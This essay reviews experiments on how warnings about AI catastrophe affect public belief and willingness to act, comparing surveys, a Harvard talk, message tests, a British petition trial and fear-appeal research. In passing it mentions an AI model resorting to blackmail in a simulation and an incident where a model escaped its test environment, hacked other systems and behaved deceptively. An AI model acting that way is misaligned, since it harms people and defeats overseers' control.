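Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested reading material much closer in length to a published scenario than five headlines are. They mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms, as "thinking" or "deciding", changes readers' opinions, and found that it made little or no difference. To check that reading could shift opinions at all, they also gave some people a "Doomsday" packet of seven to eight pages. It contained extracts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on an AI model that resorted to blackmail in a simulation.

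The 97 people who read this packet and passed a comprehension test became more pessimistic about AI. Their average rating of its effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85 on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers didn't change on average, which is a little more evidence against distraction.

People who read the Doomsday packet ended up more worried about losing control of AI than people who read neutral explainers, even though their own agreement that this might happen fell slightly, from 3.21 to 3.07. Hou and colleagues classed the evidence as inconclusive, but they had asked about mild statements beforehand, such as that people may rely too much on AI for important decisions, and stronger ones afterwards, such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced systems off. Fewer people will agree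 with the stronger statements whatever they have just read, so the fall does not show that the warning reassured anyone. Among the 718 people who read neutral explainers and answered the same questions, agreement fell by between 0.29 and 0.75 points, depending on the explainer, which is roughly 0.15 to 0.6 points more than it fell among the Doomsday readers.

The tone of a warning matters as well as its length. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna described an experiment for an Oxford master's dissertation in which 1,200 Americans read one of three articles about AI risk or were in a control group. One article covered only the dangers, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised perceived risk the most and the hopeful one the least. Of those who read the frightening article, 9% gave existential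 risk the highest possible rating, compared with 2% of the control group.

Readers also found the frightening article less credible, which limited its effect. A writer who makes a scenario scarier may therefore lose some of the benefit because fewer people believe it. But the experiment used only one article for each tone, so another difference between the articles could explain the result. Johanna also warned that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

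In a March 2024 experiment with 2,440 American adults, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told one group that AI able to replace human workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, another that it would arrive in 2030, and a third that it would arrive in 2060. They gave a control group no date. According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), earlier dates generally didn't increase concern about job loss or support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups, the warnings did raise concern about unemployment caused by technology, but still had no effect on the policies people wanted.

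Only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports the researchers' suggestion that people may have found that date more believable. If they are right, putting 2027 in a scenario's title could make it somewhat less persuasive to the general public, whatever its effect on press coverage. But the experiment used a short text about jobs, and an early date might be easier to believe in a story that explains month by month how events could move so fast.

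### Arguments with and without replies

In all these experiments, people received a message that nobody argued against. AI Impacts, a research group best known for its surveys of AI researchers, found out almost by accident how much that can matter. In September 2024 it published the results of an informal poll of about 570 Americans over four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. In the poll, described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the chance again.

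In the first round, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. If the reading had no effect and people were equally likely to raise or lower their estimates, a split that uneven would occur only about once in 80 tries. The researchers were puzzled that people often lowered their estimate while calling the argument fairly compelling.

AI Impacts eventually blamed the counterarguments listed under each argument. These were the last thing people read before giving their second estimate, and nothing on the page answered them, so a reader could easily think the argument was good but the objection was better. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because AI Impacts compared separate rounds rather than randomly assigning who saw the counterarguments. One commenter suggested following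 each counterargument with a response, which would show whether readers were weighing the objections or just agreeing with whatever they read last.

Even without counterarguments, the effect was small. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a split like that about one time in 14.

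The answer format also made a big difference. Some people typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. People using the slider changed their answers more in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit 23% again if you don't remember choosing it. People using buttons changed their answers about as often as people who typed, even though buttons should hide small changes of mind. A move from 8% to 20% stays within one range, although a move from 24% to 26% crosses into the next and counts as a large jump. People using buttons also gave much lower initial estimates. The researchers think this is because two of the buttons were for "under 1%" and "1–5%", which made very low answers seem normal.

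AI Impacts had also included a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. It did little to raise their estimates, so they weren't responding entirely at random, but its high rating is a good reason not to trust people's reports of how persuasive they find a warning. The argument from expert opinion, which said that experts put the chance of extinction at, for example, 5%, did worst at raising estimates. Another commenter pointed out that this number may have lowered people's estimates. The median estimate in the survey was 11%, so most people who took the experts seriously would have had to lower theirs.

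That commenter also doubted that ordinary people really believe there is a one-in-nine chance of extinction, because the world would look very different if they did. Polls give this some support. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of American voters thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. If many people are making up a number on the spot, it isn't surprising that a slider or a list of objections can change it.

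### An evening at Harvard

At a live event, the person giving the warning can answer objections. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people came, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after.

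In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) reported that the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Results differed greatly depending on how much people already knew about the subject.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
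| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One person had heard nothing about the subject.) The pattern makes sense, because someone who already knows the arguments learns less from hearing them again. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found something similar. After short readings on AI safety, the experts became slightly more concerned, but by too little to rule out chance. The fall among the Harvard experts is much weaker evidence, since it comes from two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, but two people could have lowered their estimates for many other reasons.

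The study's main weakness is that it had no control group. The audience knew what the speaker believed and may have felt pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. A control group that answered the same questions before and after a lecture on another subject would show how much estimates change without the talk. Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall rise. The rise was therefore very unlikely to be random drift, but the ratio doesn't show whether people were persuaded or were only being polite.

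The audience had also chosen to attend an evening event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their average estimate was already above 50% before the event, whereas AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The Harvard question included the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised the audience's answers. The 40 people who completed only the first survey might also have been less persuaded than those who completed both. If none of those 40 changed their estimates, the average rise would be about 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

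Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study, so he had an obvious interest in the result, and Kestin had run the conversation. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, and they were open about the study's limits. People became more confident in their estimates, especially those who knew little beforehand, whose confidence rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares interpret this as people genuinely updating their beliefs. It could equally mean that an hour with a skilled advocate makes newcomers surer than they should be about a question on which experts disagree. A separate team would have been better placed to judge that interpretation.

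### Why an hour moves people differently from a page

Two earlier studies tested shorter messages than the Harvard event. In December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of such risks, showed 500 Americans and Dutch people a single article or video about AI. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* reports that their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. In April 2023 the group tested seven more items on 350 Americans, and the average rise was between about 4 and 11 percentage points, depending on the item. The largest rise followed an article by Yudkowsky in *Time* calling for AI development to be shut down. Neither study had a control group.

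| Study | Message | Compared with | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Five headlines | A random group that read none | +0.25 to +0.28 on a five-point scale of AI's capability to cause catastrophe |
| Hou and colleagues | Seven to eight pages | The same people beforehand | −0.40 on a five-point scale of AI's effect on society |
| AI Impacts | One argument, without counterarguments | The same people beforehand | +1.3 percentage points |
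| Existential Risk Observatory, 2022 | One article or video | The same people beforehand | +6.8 percentage points |
| Kestin and Soares | An event of about an hour | The same people beforehand | +6.4 percentage points |

The five-point scales don't convert into probabilities, but a change of a quarter of a point is about 6% of the distance from one to five, and a change of 0.40 is 10%. All these effects are modest. The typical reader of a warning becomes somewhat more worried, but there is no evidence here that one text convinces large numbers of people.

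On average, the hour-long Harvard talk raised estimates no more than a single article or video did, but the audiences were very different. Before seeing any material, only about 7% of the people in the 2022 study named AI when asked for three possible causes of human extinction, so nearly all of them were probably new to the subject. Most of the Harvard audience already knew at least a moderate amount about it. A fairer comparison is with the 15 people there who knew only a little, whose average estimate rose by 12 points, nearly twice as much as in the 2022 study. This is weak evidence, because 15 volunteers at a book talk is a small sample and the survey recorded answers in bands as much as 20 points wide, so one changed answer could add a lot to the average.

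If the difference is real, the most likely reason is that a live event leaves fewer objections unanswered. In the AI Impacts survey, unanswered counterarguments apparently reversed the effect of an argument, whereas Soares could reply to each one that Kestin raised. An hour also gives people time to follow an argument with several steps. The Existential Risk Observatory found that longer articles and articles from outlets readers trusted tended to raise awareness in more readers, although both patterns had exceptions. Harvard is trusted more than most websites, which may also have helped Soares. Social pressure is stronger in a lecture hall than in an online survey, and it would inflate the reported change without changing anyone's beliefs.

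A published scenario reaches far more people than a talk, but they may stop after the first page or go straight from the scenario to a hostile review. None of these experiments tested a long narrative like *AI 2027* alongside competing messages, and in all of them researchers took the final measurements in the same session that participants received the message. The Existential Risk Observatory cited earlier research suggesting that about half of such an effect tends to last. If that applies here, the 6.8-point rise in its first study would shrink to about 3.4 points.

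## Experiments on whether warnings make people act

The experiments on belief rarely measured whether people acted on their concern, such as by signing a petition or joining a protest. Two studies since late 2025 have compared how well warnings about different harms might prompt such acts. Warnings about extinction ranked last in both, but the results for warnings about jobs differed. Only one study gave people anything to sign.

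### Choosing between short messages

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025 to find the messages most likely to make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a local representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

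Their method, maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose. Each question displayed four of the 18 messages at random, and the respondent picked the most compelling and the least compelling. Everyone answered 15 of these questions, which makes 1,063 × 15 × 4 = 63,780 appearances in total, or about 3,543 for each message. A simple score for a message is

(times chosen best − times chosen worst) ÷ times shown

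A message would score +1 if everyone who saw it chose it as best and −1 if everyone who saw it chose it as worst. Three invented messages illustrate the scoring.

| Invented message | Chosen best | Chosen worst | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Popular | 1,300 | 500 | +0.23 |
| Bland | 600 | 600 | 0.00 |
| Divisive | 1,000 | 1,700 | −0.20 |

The popular message, for example, scores (1,300 − 500) ÷ 3,543, or about 0.23. People can't favour every message at once, so this method is closer to real competition for attention than the separate ratings Hoes and Gilardi collected.

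Messages about jobs had the highest average score, those about children also did well, and those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately. Respondents tended to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest overall. In their abstract, Trippenbach and colleagues call it the lowest theme in every demographic group, but in their detailed results it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 and second from bottom in some other groups. Transformer, apparently citing this test, later wrote that existential risk was last on the public's list of AI concerns in every group. That overstates the result, both because existential risk was not last in every group and because the test compared messages rather than concerns. Someone can be very worried about extinction but unmoved by a particular sentence about it.

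Each theme had only three messages, so one weak message can lower the average considerably. The average for mental health rose to zero when Trippenbach and colleagues left out the message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". Existential risk may be a poor theme, or the three messages about it may have been poorly written. None of the 18 messages resembled a long narrative such as *AI 2027*.

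A ranking of preferences also can't show how much any message changes behaviour. Every question produces exactly one "best" and one "worst", so the 18 scores always average zero. The ranking could look the same whether all 18 messages would bring people out to protest or none would. Nobody in the survey signed or sent anything, either.

An average score also doesn't show how many people found a message the most compelling, and those people can matter most to a campaign. In the invented table, the divisive message has the worst score, but people chose it as best 1,000 times, compared with 600 for the bland one. If only those people go on to act, the divisive message would recruit more activists. Extinction warnings could work this way, since a few people have changed careers over them while most have ignored them. A campaign that needs a thousand committed volunteers rather than a majority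 should therefore care more about the number of "best" choices than the average.

The result for jobs has a different weakness. Trippenbach and colleagues also ran focus groups, in which people cared deeply about losing work to AI but rarely connected this to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position. Many people may therefore agree with a message about jobs, but few may write to Congress about it.

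Searching Google is a very mild form of action. Trippenbach and colleagues examined search trends from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, a warning signed by the heads of the leading AI companies. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when they rose amid news coverage of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had been talking to a chatbot. His death seems to have led more people to look up regulation than the warning did, although search data can't establish the reason. Google's charts show searches relative to their highest point, so "near zero" means few compared with the peak.

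Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to interest the public in AI risks. Their co-authors come from Blue State, a campaigning agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The paper names no funder. All three organisations have a professional interest in finding messages that work, though not necessarily in showing that messages about jobs work better than messages about extinction. But the paper presents the test as validation of an argument it has already made, and it mentions no preregistered hypotheses.

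### A British trial with a real petition

Social Change Lab's March 2026 trial was better designed for measuring action. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a technology entrepreneur, summarises the results. The lab registered its plan in advance, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, and measured how willing they were to act. On an index of up to 100, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

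The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab expressed the other scores relative to environmental harm. If so, a score of 14 means that extinction had about a seventh of the effect of environmental harm, not that 14% of readers were willing to act. The index doesn't show how large either effect was. If the lab measured willingness on a seven-point scale, increases of 0.7 points for environmental harm and 0.1 for extinction would produce the same scores as increases of 0.07 and 0.01, but only the larger increases would matter to a campaigner.

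Over a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. This is the best evidence so far that people who have just read about harms from AI will act, although signing takes only a few seconds. The post reports only the total for all participants, so it is unclear whether people who read about extinction signed less often than people who read about the environment.

In its funding appeal on Manifund, a website where donors back individual projects, Social Change Lab planned eight conditions, with harms such as job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and existential risk. If the lab kept to eight equal groups, each had about 433 people. With roughly a quarter of people signing, two groups would have to differ by about six percentage points to pass the usual test of statistical significance. If the lab compared all 28 pairs of groups and corrected for the number of comparisons,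 the difference would have to be about nine points. The index scores of 100 and 14 can't by themselves establish that the petition results differed by enough to pass either test.

According to the LessWrong post, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Present harm and concern for other people also helped turn worry into action. The lab assigned reading material at random, but it couldn't assign anger, and people who already distrusted AI companies may have been both angrier and more willing to sign. The news also affected the answers. Anger about child safety surged in participants' written comments during the week when the scandal over Grok, a chatbot that was generating sexualised images of real people, peaked.

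A second account of the lab's research, the Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), reported that AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern, and inferred that it was the most likely cause of protest. If people were nevertheless most willing to act on environmental harm, it was a mistake to predict protest from concern.

The LessWrong post finds the same pattern outside the survey. PauseAI's biggest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. However, signing a petition is much easier than going to a march. The Pennsylvania residents also had a nearby site to defend and a planning decision to influence, whereas the London protest could not have stopped superintelligence on its own. The difference in numbers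 may depend more on whether people think they can win than on whether they care.

Social Change Lab is a British organisation that has studied and advised protest movements. Its recent donors include the Climate Emergency Fund and the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, but it isn't clear who paid for this trial. In early December 2025, the funding appeal, Nadel's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* (2025), had raised nothing towards its minimum of $25,000. A funder of climate protest might welcome a result that put environmental harm first, but registering the plan in advance would have made it harder to bias the analysis that way.

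### Why the two studies disagree about jobs

Jobs came top in the American test but scored only 58 in the British trial, partly because the studies tested different harms. An environmental theme won the British trial, and the American test didn't include one. The British trial left out children's relationships with AI companions, a subject close to the American runner-up. In both studies jobs did much better than extinction.

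An American test with an environmental theme might now produce a result closer to the British one. Labow (2026), in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI*, reported that the public was also worried about how data centres affect electricity prices, power outages and water supplies. These are local problems that residents can raise at a council meeting.

The studies also asked people to do different things. People choosing the most compelling of four sentences are mostly judging the sentences, while their willingness to act depends on whether political action seems like a sensible response. The American focus groups suggest that many people don't think political action is a sensible response to job loss. They may also expect other people to be the ones who lose their jobs. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest,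 study finds* reports that fear about AI's effect on jobs is widespread in Britain, but that people worry somewhat less about their own. Someone who expects other people to lose their jobs can find a warning compelling without feeling a need to sign a petition.

National differences may matter too. Trippenbach and colleagues think inflation and living costs made American workers more sensitive to the threat of unemployment. Social Change Lab originally planned to run its experiment in both countries. That would be a good way to test whether the country makes a difference, because the harms, wording and outcome could stay the same.

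### Moving from present harms to future ones

Campaigners can warn about more than one harm. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the American research firm Engagious, describes an attempt to use present harms to introduce catastrophic ones. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down while they listen to a message, so researchers can see when listeners lose interest or stop believing it. Engagious ran two rounds in July and August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

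The message that worked best began with current problems such as jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy. It then moved to an emerging problem, a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In that incident, an OpenAI model escaped its sealed test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. The next part covered future dangers: people using AI to cause a catastrophe or gain control over others, and AI itself becoming a threat. The message ended with six policies, including government testing of AI systems, a "kill switch" and compulsory reporting of incidents.

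Engagious added the middle step in the second round. In the first, it had tried to make future dangers believable by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Engagious then replaced them with the Hugging Face incident, which most participants had never heard of, and reported a "sizable persuasive effect" and many horrified reactions. Participants began mentioning *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, though Engagious had acknowledged in the new script that the danger sounded like science fiction.

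The tests don't show that a real incident persuades people better than an expert warning does, because Engagious changed several things between the rounds. It added the incident and the remarks about Hollywood, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which hadn't appealed to users who didn't feel any dumber, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. No comparison group heard the same material in reverse order, starting with extinction. The tests therefore support the idea that this sequence can work, but they don't establish that it works better than another one. Engagious expected before it began that present concerns should come first.

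Focus groups are better for learning how people reason than for measuring how many are persuaded. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a sensible way to use them. Its researchers ran a survey experiment, then took the messages that had done well to six group discussions, with 36 people in total, to examine how each one shifted the conversation. Engagious's groups were useful in the same way, showing that conservatives disliked "more regulation" as an idea but grudgingly accepted specific rules, and that some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Participants can also influence one another, so agreement among twelve people in a group doesn't count as twelve independent results. Engagious's summary doesn't give the number of participants or name a client, but the description of its scripts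 as "pro-safety" and "opposition" suggests that somebody was preparing a campaign.

In the first round, participants supported all six policies whether or not they were worried about catastrophic risks. This makes the debate about extinction messages less important, because some of those policies, such as testing and incident reports, could reduce existential risk, and people might support them without believing in that risk.

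Trippenbach and colleagues similarly argue that public anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to testing before release, independent audits, liability rules and whistleblower protections, which would also help with more extreme risks. They admit that lawmakers might stop at age limits for chatbots. In 2025 California passed one law on companion chatbots and another on catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI, but that doesn't establish that concern about companion chatbots helped to pass the second law. Nobody has yet tested whether people who join a campaign about children or data centres later support limits on superintelligence.

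### Why extinction might fail to move people

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why extinction messages are weak. They took all three from research on other subjects and acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI.

According to terror management theory, reminders of death cause anxiety, and people defend themselves by clinging to their self-esteem and their view of the world. On this account, readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notice the title and then push the thought away. In a classic experiment supporting the theory, American students wrote about either their own death or watching television. Those who wrote about death showed a stronger preference for an author who praised the United States over one who criticised it. In Many Labs 4, a large replication project, psychologists at more than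 a dozen laboratories repeated this experiment and could not reproduce the effect, with or without advice from the original researchers. Some supporters of the theory objected to how the project selected its data. One failed replication doesn't refute every experiment in the field, but it does make the theory a weak basis for advice to campaigners.

The theory also fits the message test badly. Weapons of mass destruction are at least as strong a reminder of death as superintelligence, yet messages about them did better than messages about existential risk. When people in the focus groups discussed children, one of the strongest themes, they kept returning to the deaths of Adam Raine and another teenager, Sewell Setzer. Mentioning death evidently isn't enough to make people stop paying attention. A direct test would compare a warning that AI will kill everyone with a warning that humans will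 survive but permanently lose control. If fear of death is the obstacle, more people should act on the second warning.

Paid surveys could still miss the kind of avoidance the theory predicts, because respondents have to look at a message they might scroll past on their phones. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes an experiment that avoids this problem. Researchers working with Extinction Rebellion randomly varied Facebook advertisements for local climate events, reaching over 350,000 users in three British cities, and studied which ones attracted people. A similar experiment on AI could count how many people ignored an extinction warning as well as how many signed a petition after reading it.

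Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling. If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every four months, it reaches 2⁹, or 512, after three years. Someone who sees it grow by 1 in the first four months and expects the same increase every four months will predict 10. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that *AI 2027* feels unrealistic to readers who make this mistake. The bias is well established and could explain why early dates seem hard to believe. But it can't easily explain why people prefer one short message to another, because warnings that AI will soon replace most workers also depend on rapid progress, and jobs was the strongest theme in the American test.

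The third explanation is the self-reference effect, the tendency to remember information better when people connect it with themselves. Few readers can connect an AI takeover with anything in their own lives. But remembering something isn't the same as acting on it, and the detailed results don't follow self-interest closely. Respondents aged 65 and over, many of whom have presumably retired, were among the most responsive to messages about jobs. People without children ranked the children theme second. Concern for others also predicted action in the British trial. A looser version, that people respond to harms they can picture happening to someone, fits these results much better, although it is no longer really a self-reference effect.

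A simpler possibility is that most people don't expect AI to cause extinction. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century. It estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. People have little reason to sign a petition against something they don't expect to happen, even if they aren't defending themselves against thoughts of death. Weapons of mass destruction did better than existential risk in the American test, as this explanation would predict. The conservatives in the Engagious groups also fit this explanation, since they dismissed future dangers as speculation until they heard about a real incident.

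If people fail to act on warnings mainly because they don't believe them, a detailed scenario has an advantage over a one-sentence warning because it can explain how the disaster could happen. Researchers could test this by giving one group a single sentence about extinction, another a full scenario and a third an unrelated text, then offering all three the same petition. If the scenario made extinction seem likelier than the sentence did but produced no more signatures, disbelief wouldn't be the main obstacle, and campaigners would need to find out whether people thought signing would make any difference.

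## Evidence from health campaigns, climate messages and films about nuclear war

People can believe a warning and still do nothing because they doubt that anything they could do would help. Psychologists who study health campaigns call the belief that a response would work, and that one can carry it out, efficacy. They have argued for decades about how much the effect of a frightening message depends on it, and they have far more experiments than researchers who study warnings about AI. Research on climate change and nuclear war adds evidence about dangers that no individual can remove alone. Health campaigns are an imperfect comparison, because a reader of *AI 2027* can't stop an AI company the way a smoker can give up cigarettes, and no disaster of the kind it describes has ever happened.

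### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte set out the extended parallel process model to explain why fear appeals (messages that describe a threat to change attitudes or behaviour) work on some people and not on others. According to the model, people first judge how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they lose interest. If it frightens them, they then consider whether they can do anything about it. Those who think they can will try to control the danger, for example by getting a vaccine, while the rest will try to control their fear by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or dismissing the message as manipulative.

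*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) illustrates the two parts of efficacy with real messages. Response efficacy is the belief that an action works, which a leaflet aims to encourage by saying that vaccination is the best protection against tetanus. Self-efficacy is the belief that one can take the action, which a message about cyberattacks aims to encourage by saying how easy it is to log out and choose a secure password.

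*AI 2027* is very high in threat and very low in efficacy, since its readers have no part in the committee vote that decides humanity's fate. The model therefore predicts that many readers will deny the danger or stop thinking about it. Offering readers a petition would only partly solve the problem, because signing is easy but they may doubt that it would restrain an AI company.

### What the health experiments found

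*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest pooled analysis of fear appeals, is encouraging for people who publish warnings. It combined 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 people in total. Each sample compared a group that received a frightening message with a group that received a milder message, a neutral one or none. The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour combined was d = 0.29, where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. This means the average person who received the frightening message moved further in the intended direction than about 61% of the comparison group.

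Messages that included a statement about efficacy had a larger effect (0.43) than those that didn't (0.21). Since the effect was positive even without such a statement, Tannenbaum and colleagues rejected the idea that fear appeals backfire when they lack one. They also found that very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones, although only 21 samples tested this. If the same is true of AI scenarios, an author gains little by making a moderately frightening scenario more frightening.

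Two years earlier, in *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) had reached a much less encouraging conclusion. They included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured what people did, and six studies qualified. Threat changed behaviour when efficacy was high (d = 0.31) but had no significant effect when it was low. On the blog Sciencer (2016), one of the three researchers explained that earlier reviews had been too lenient in selecting studies. In *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*, Kok, Peters and colleagues (2018) argued that frightening people changes their behaviour only in "specific, rare circumstances".

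| | Tannenbaum and colleagues | Peters and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | 248 samples | 6 studies |
| Outcome | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour, combined | Behaviour only |
| Efficacy comparison | Messages with and without an efficacy statement, mostly from different studies | High and low efficacy within the same study |
| Effect of threat with efficacy | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Effect of threat without efficacy | 0.21 | Not significant |

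The two teams' results conflict less than their conclusions. People's stated intentions are easier to change than their behaviour, so an average effect that includes attitudes will tend to be larger than one based on behaviour alone. Only one of the 54 articles in a recent review of vaccination campaigns, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference.

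The comparisons also define low efficacy differently. A message with no efficacy statement can still reach people who already know what to do. In one experiment that Tannenbaum and colleagues included, a frightening message about tetanus worked about equally well with an efficacy statement (0.52) and without one (0.59), probably because everyone knows that vaccines exist and where to get them. Giving up smoking is hard, and many smokers have already failed at it. In another included experiment, a frightening message about smoking had no effect on intentions when it came with weak efficacy information (−0.01) and a large effect when it came with strong information (0.81).

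Readers of AI scenarios are probably more like the smokers, because they have no obvious equivalent of a vaccine. The 0.21 figure for messages without efficacy statements is therefore probably too high for them. Both sides of the dispute expect threats to have a small effect at best on people who feel unable to respond, unless something also makes them feel more able to. They disagree about whether the effect on those people is only weak or can be harmful.

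The type of efficacy information matters too. Bigsby and Albarracín pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 people and found that fear appeals had more influence on intentions and behaviour when they said that the recommended action works. Telling people that they were capable of taking the action made no difference. This isn't an independent check on the 2015 analysis, because Albarracín worked on both and the datasets overlap considerably. Most of the experiments also didn't randomly assign the efficacy information, so messages that included it may have differed in other ways.

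Still, if the finding applies to AI, campaigners would do better to explain why a law or treaty would work, and how public pressure could bring it about, than to keep making it easier to email a representative. Explaining this honestly is much harder for AI than for tetanus, because experts disagree about which measures would be effective and no trial has tested them.

A small average effect can also hide a useful effect on some readers. Suppose that 10% of a scenario's readers feel high efficacy, and that the threat affects them by 0.31 standard deviations and no one else at all. The average effect would be 0.031, and an experiment would need about 16,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Most researchers would conclude that the scenario did nothing. Yet if a million people read it, it would have influenced 100,000 of them, far more than have ever joined a protest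 about AI.

The health experiments have other limits as a guide to AI. More than half of the samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues used consisted of university students. Only 43 samples concerned subjects other than health, though the average effect in those was about the same (0.31). Nearly all the recommended actions, such as flossing or wearing a seat belt, would protect the person who took them. But someone who campaigns for AI regulation gets the same protection from it as someone who doesn't, so even a frightened person who thinks the campaign will succeed has a reason to leave it to others.

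### Doom and gloom in 63 countries

Climate change is a closer match to AI risk, since one person's efforts make almost no difference to it. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 ways of encouraging action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Behavioural scientists had proposed these interventions, which included reading about the scientific consensus and writing a letter to a member of a future generation. Another tried to induce negative emotions with "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change. A control group read a passage from a literary text.

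The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for policies such as carbon taxes, and willingness to post a fact about diet and emissions on social media. Finally, participants could do the tedious task of searching pages of numbers for certain combinations. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed, up to eight.

| Outcome | Effect of the negative-emotion messages |
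| --- | --- |
| Belief | At most 2.3 points out of 100, which was the effect of the most successful intervention |
| Policy support | Less than 2.6 points out of 100 on average, and negative among people with low to moderate belief in climate change |
| Sharing | Up 12.1%, the largest increase of the 11, including among people who generally doubted climate change |
| Tree planting | Down |

The doom-and-gloom message led to more sharing than any other intervention in the experiment, but to less tree planting than a page of literature did. This pattern could easily mislead someone who publishes AI scenarios, because shares and views are the first results an author sees.

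The interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so participants may have planted fewer trees because they had already spent several minutes on the survey and wanted to finish. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five interventions increased tree planting, but the negative-emotion messages did not. The researchers also suggest that vivid consequences may make planting a tree seem futile, which would be a failure of response efficacy. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

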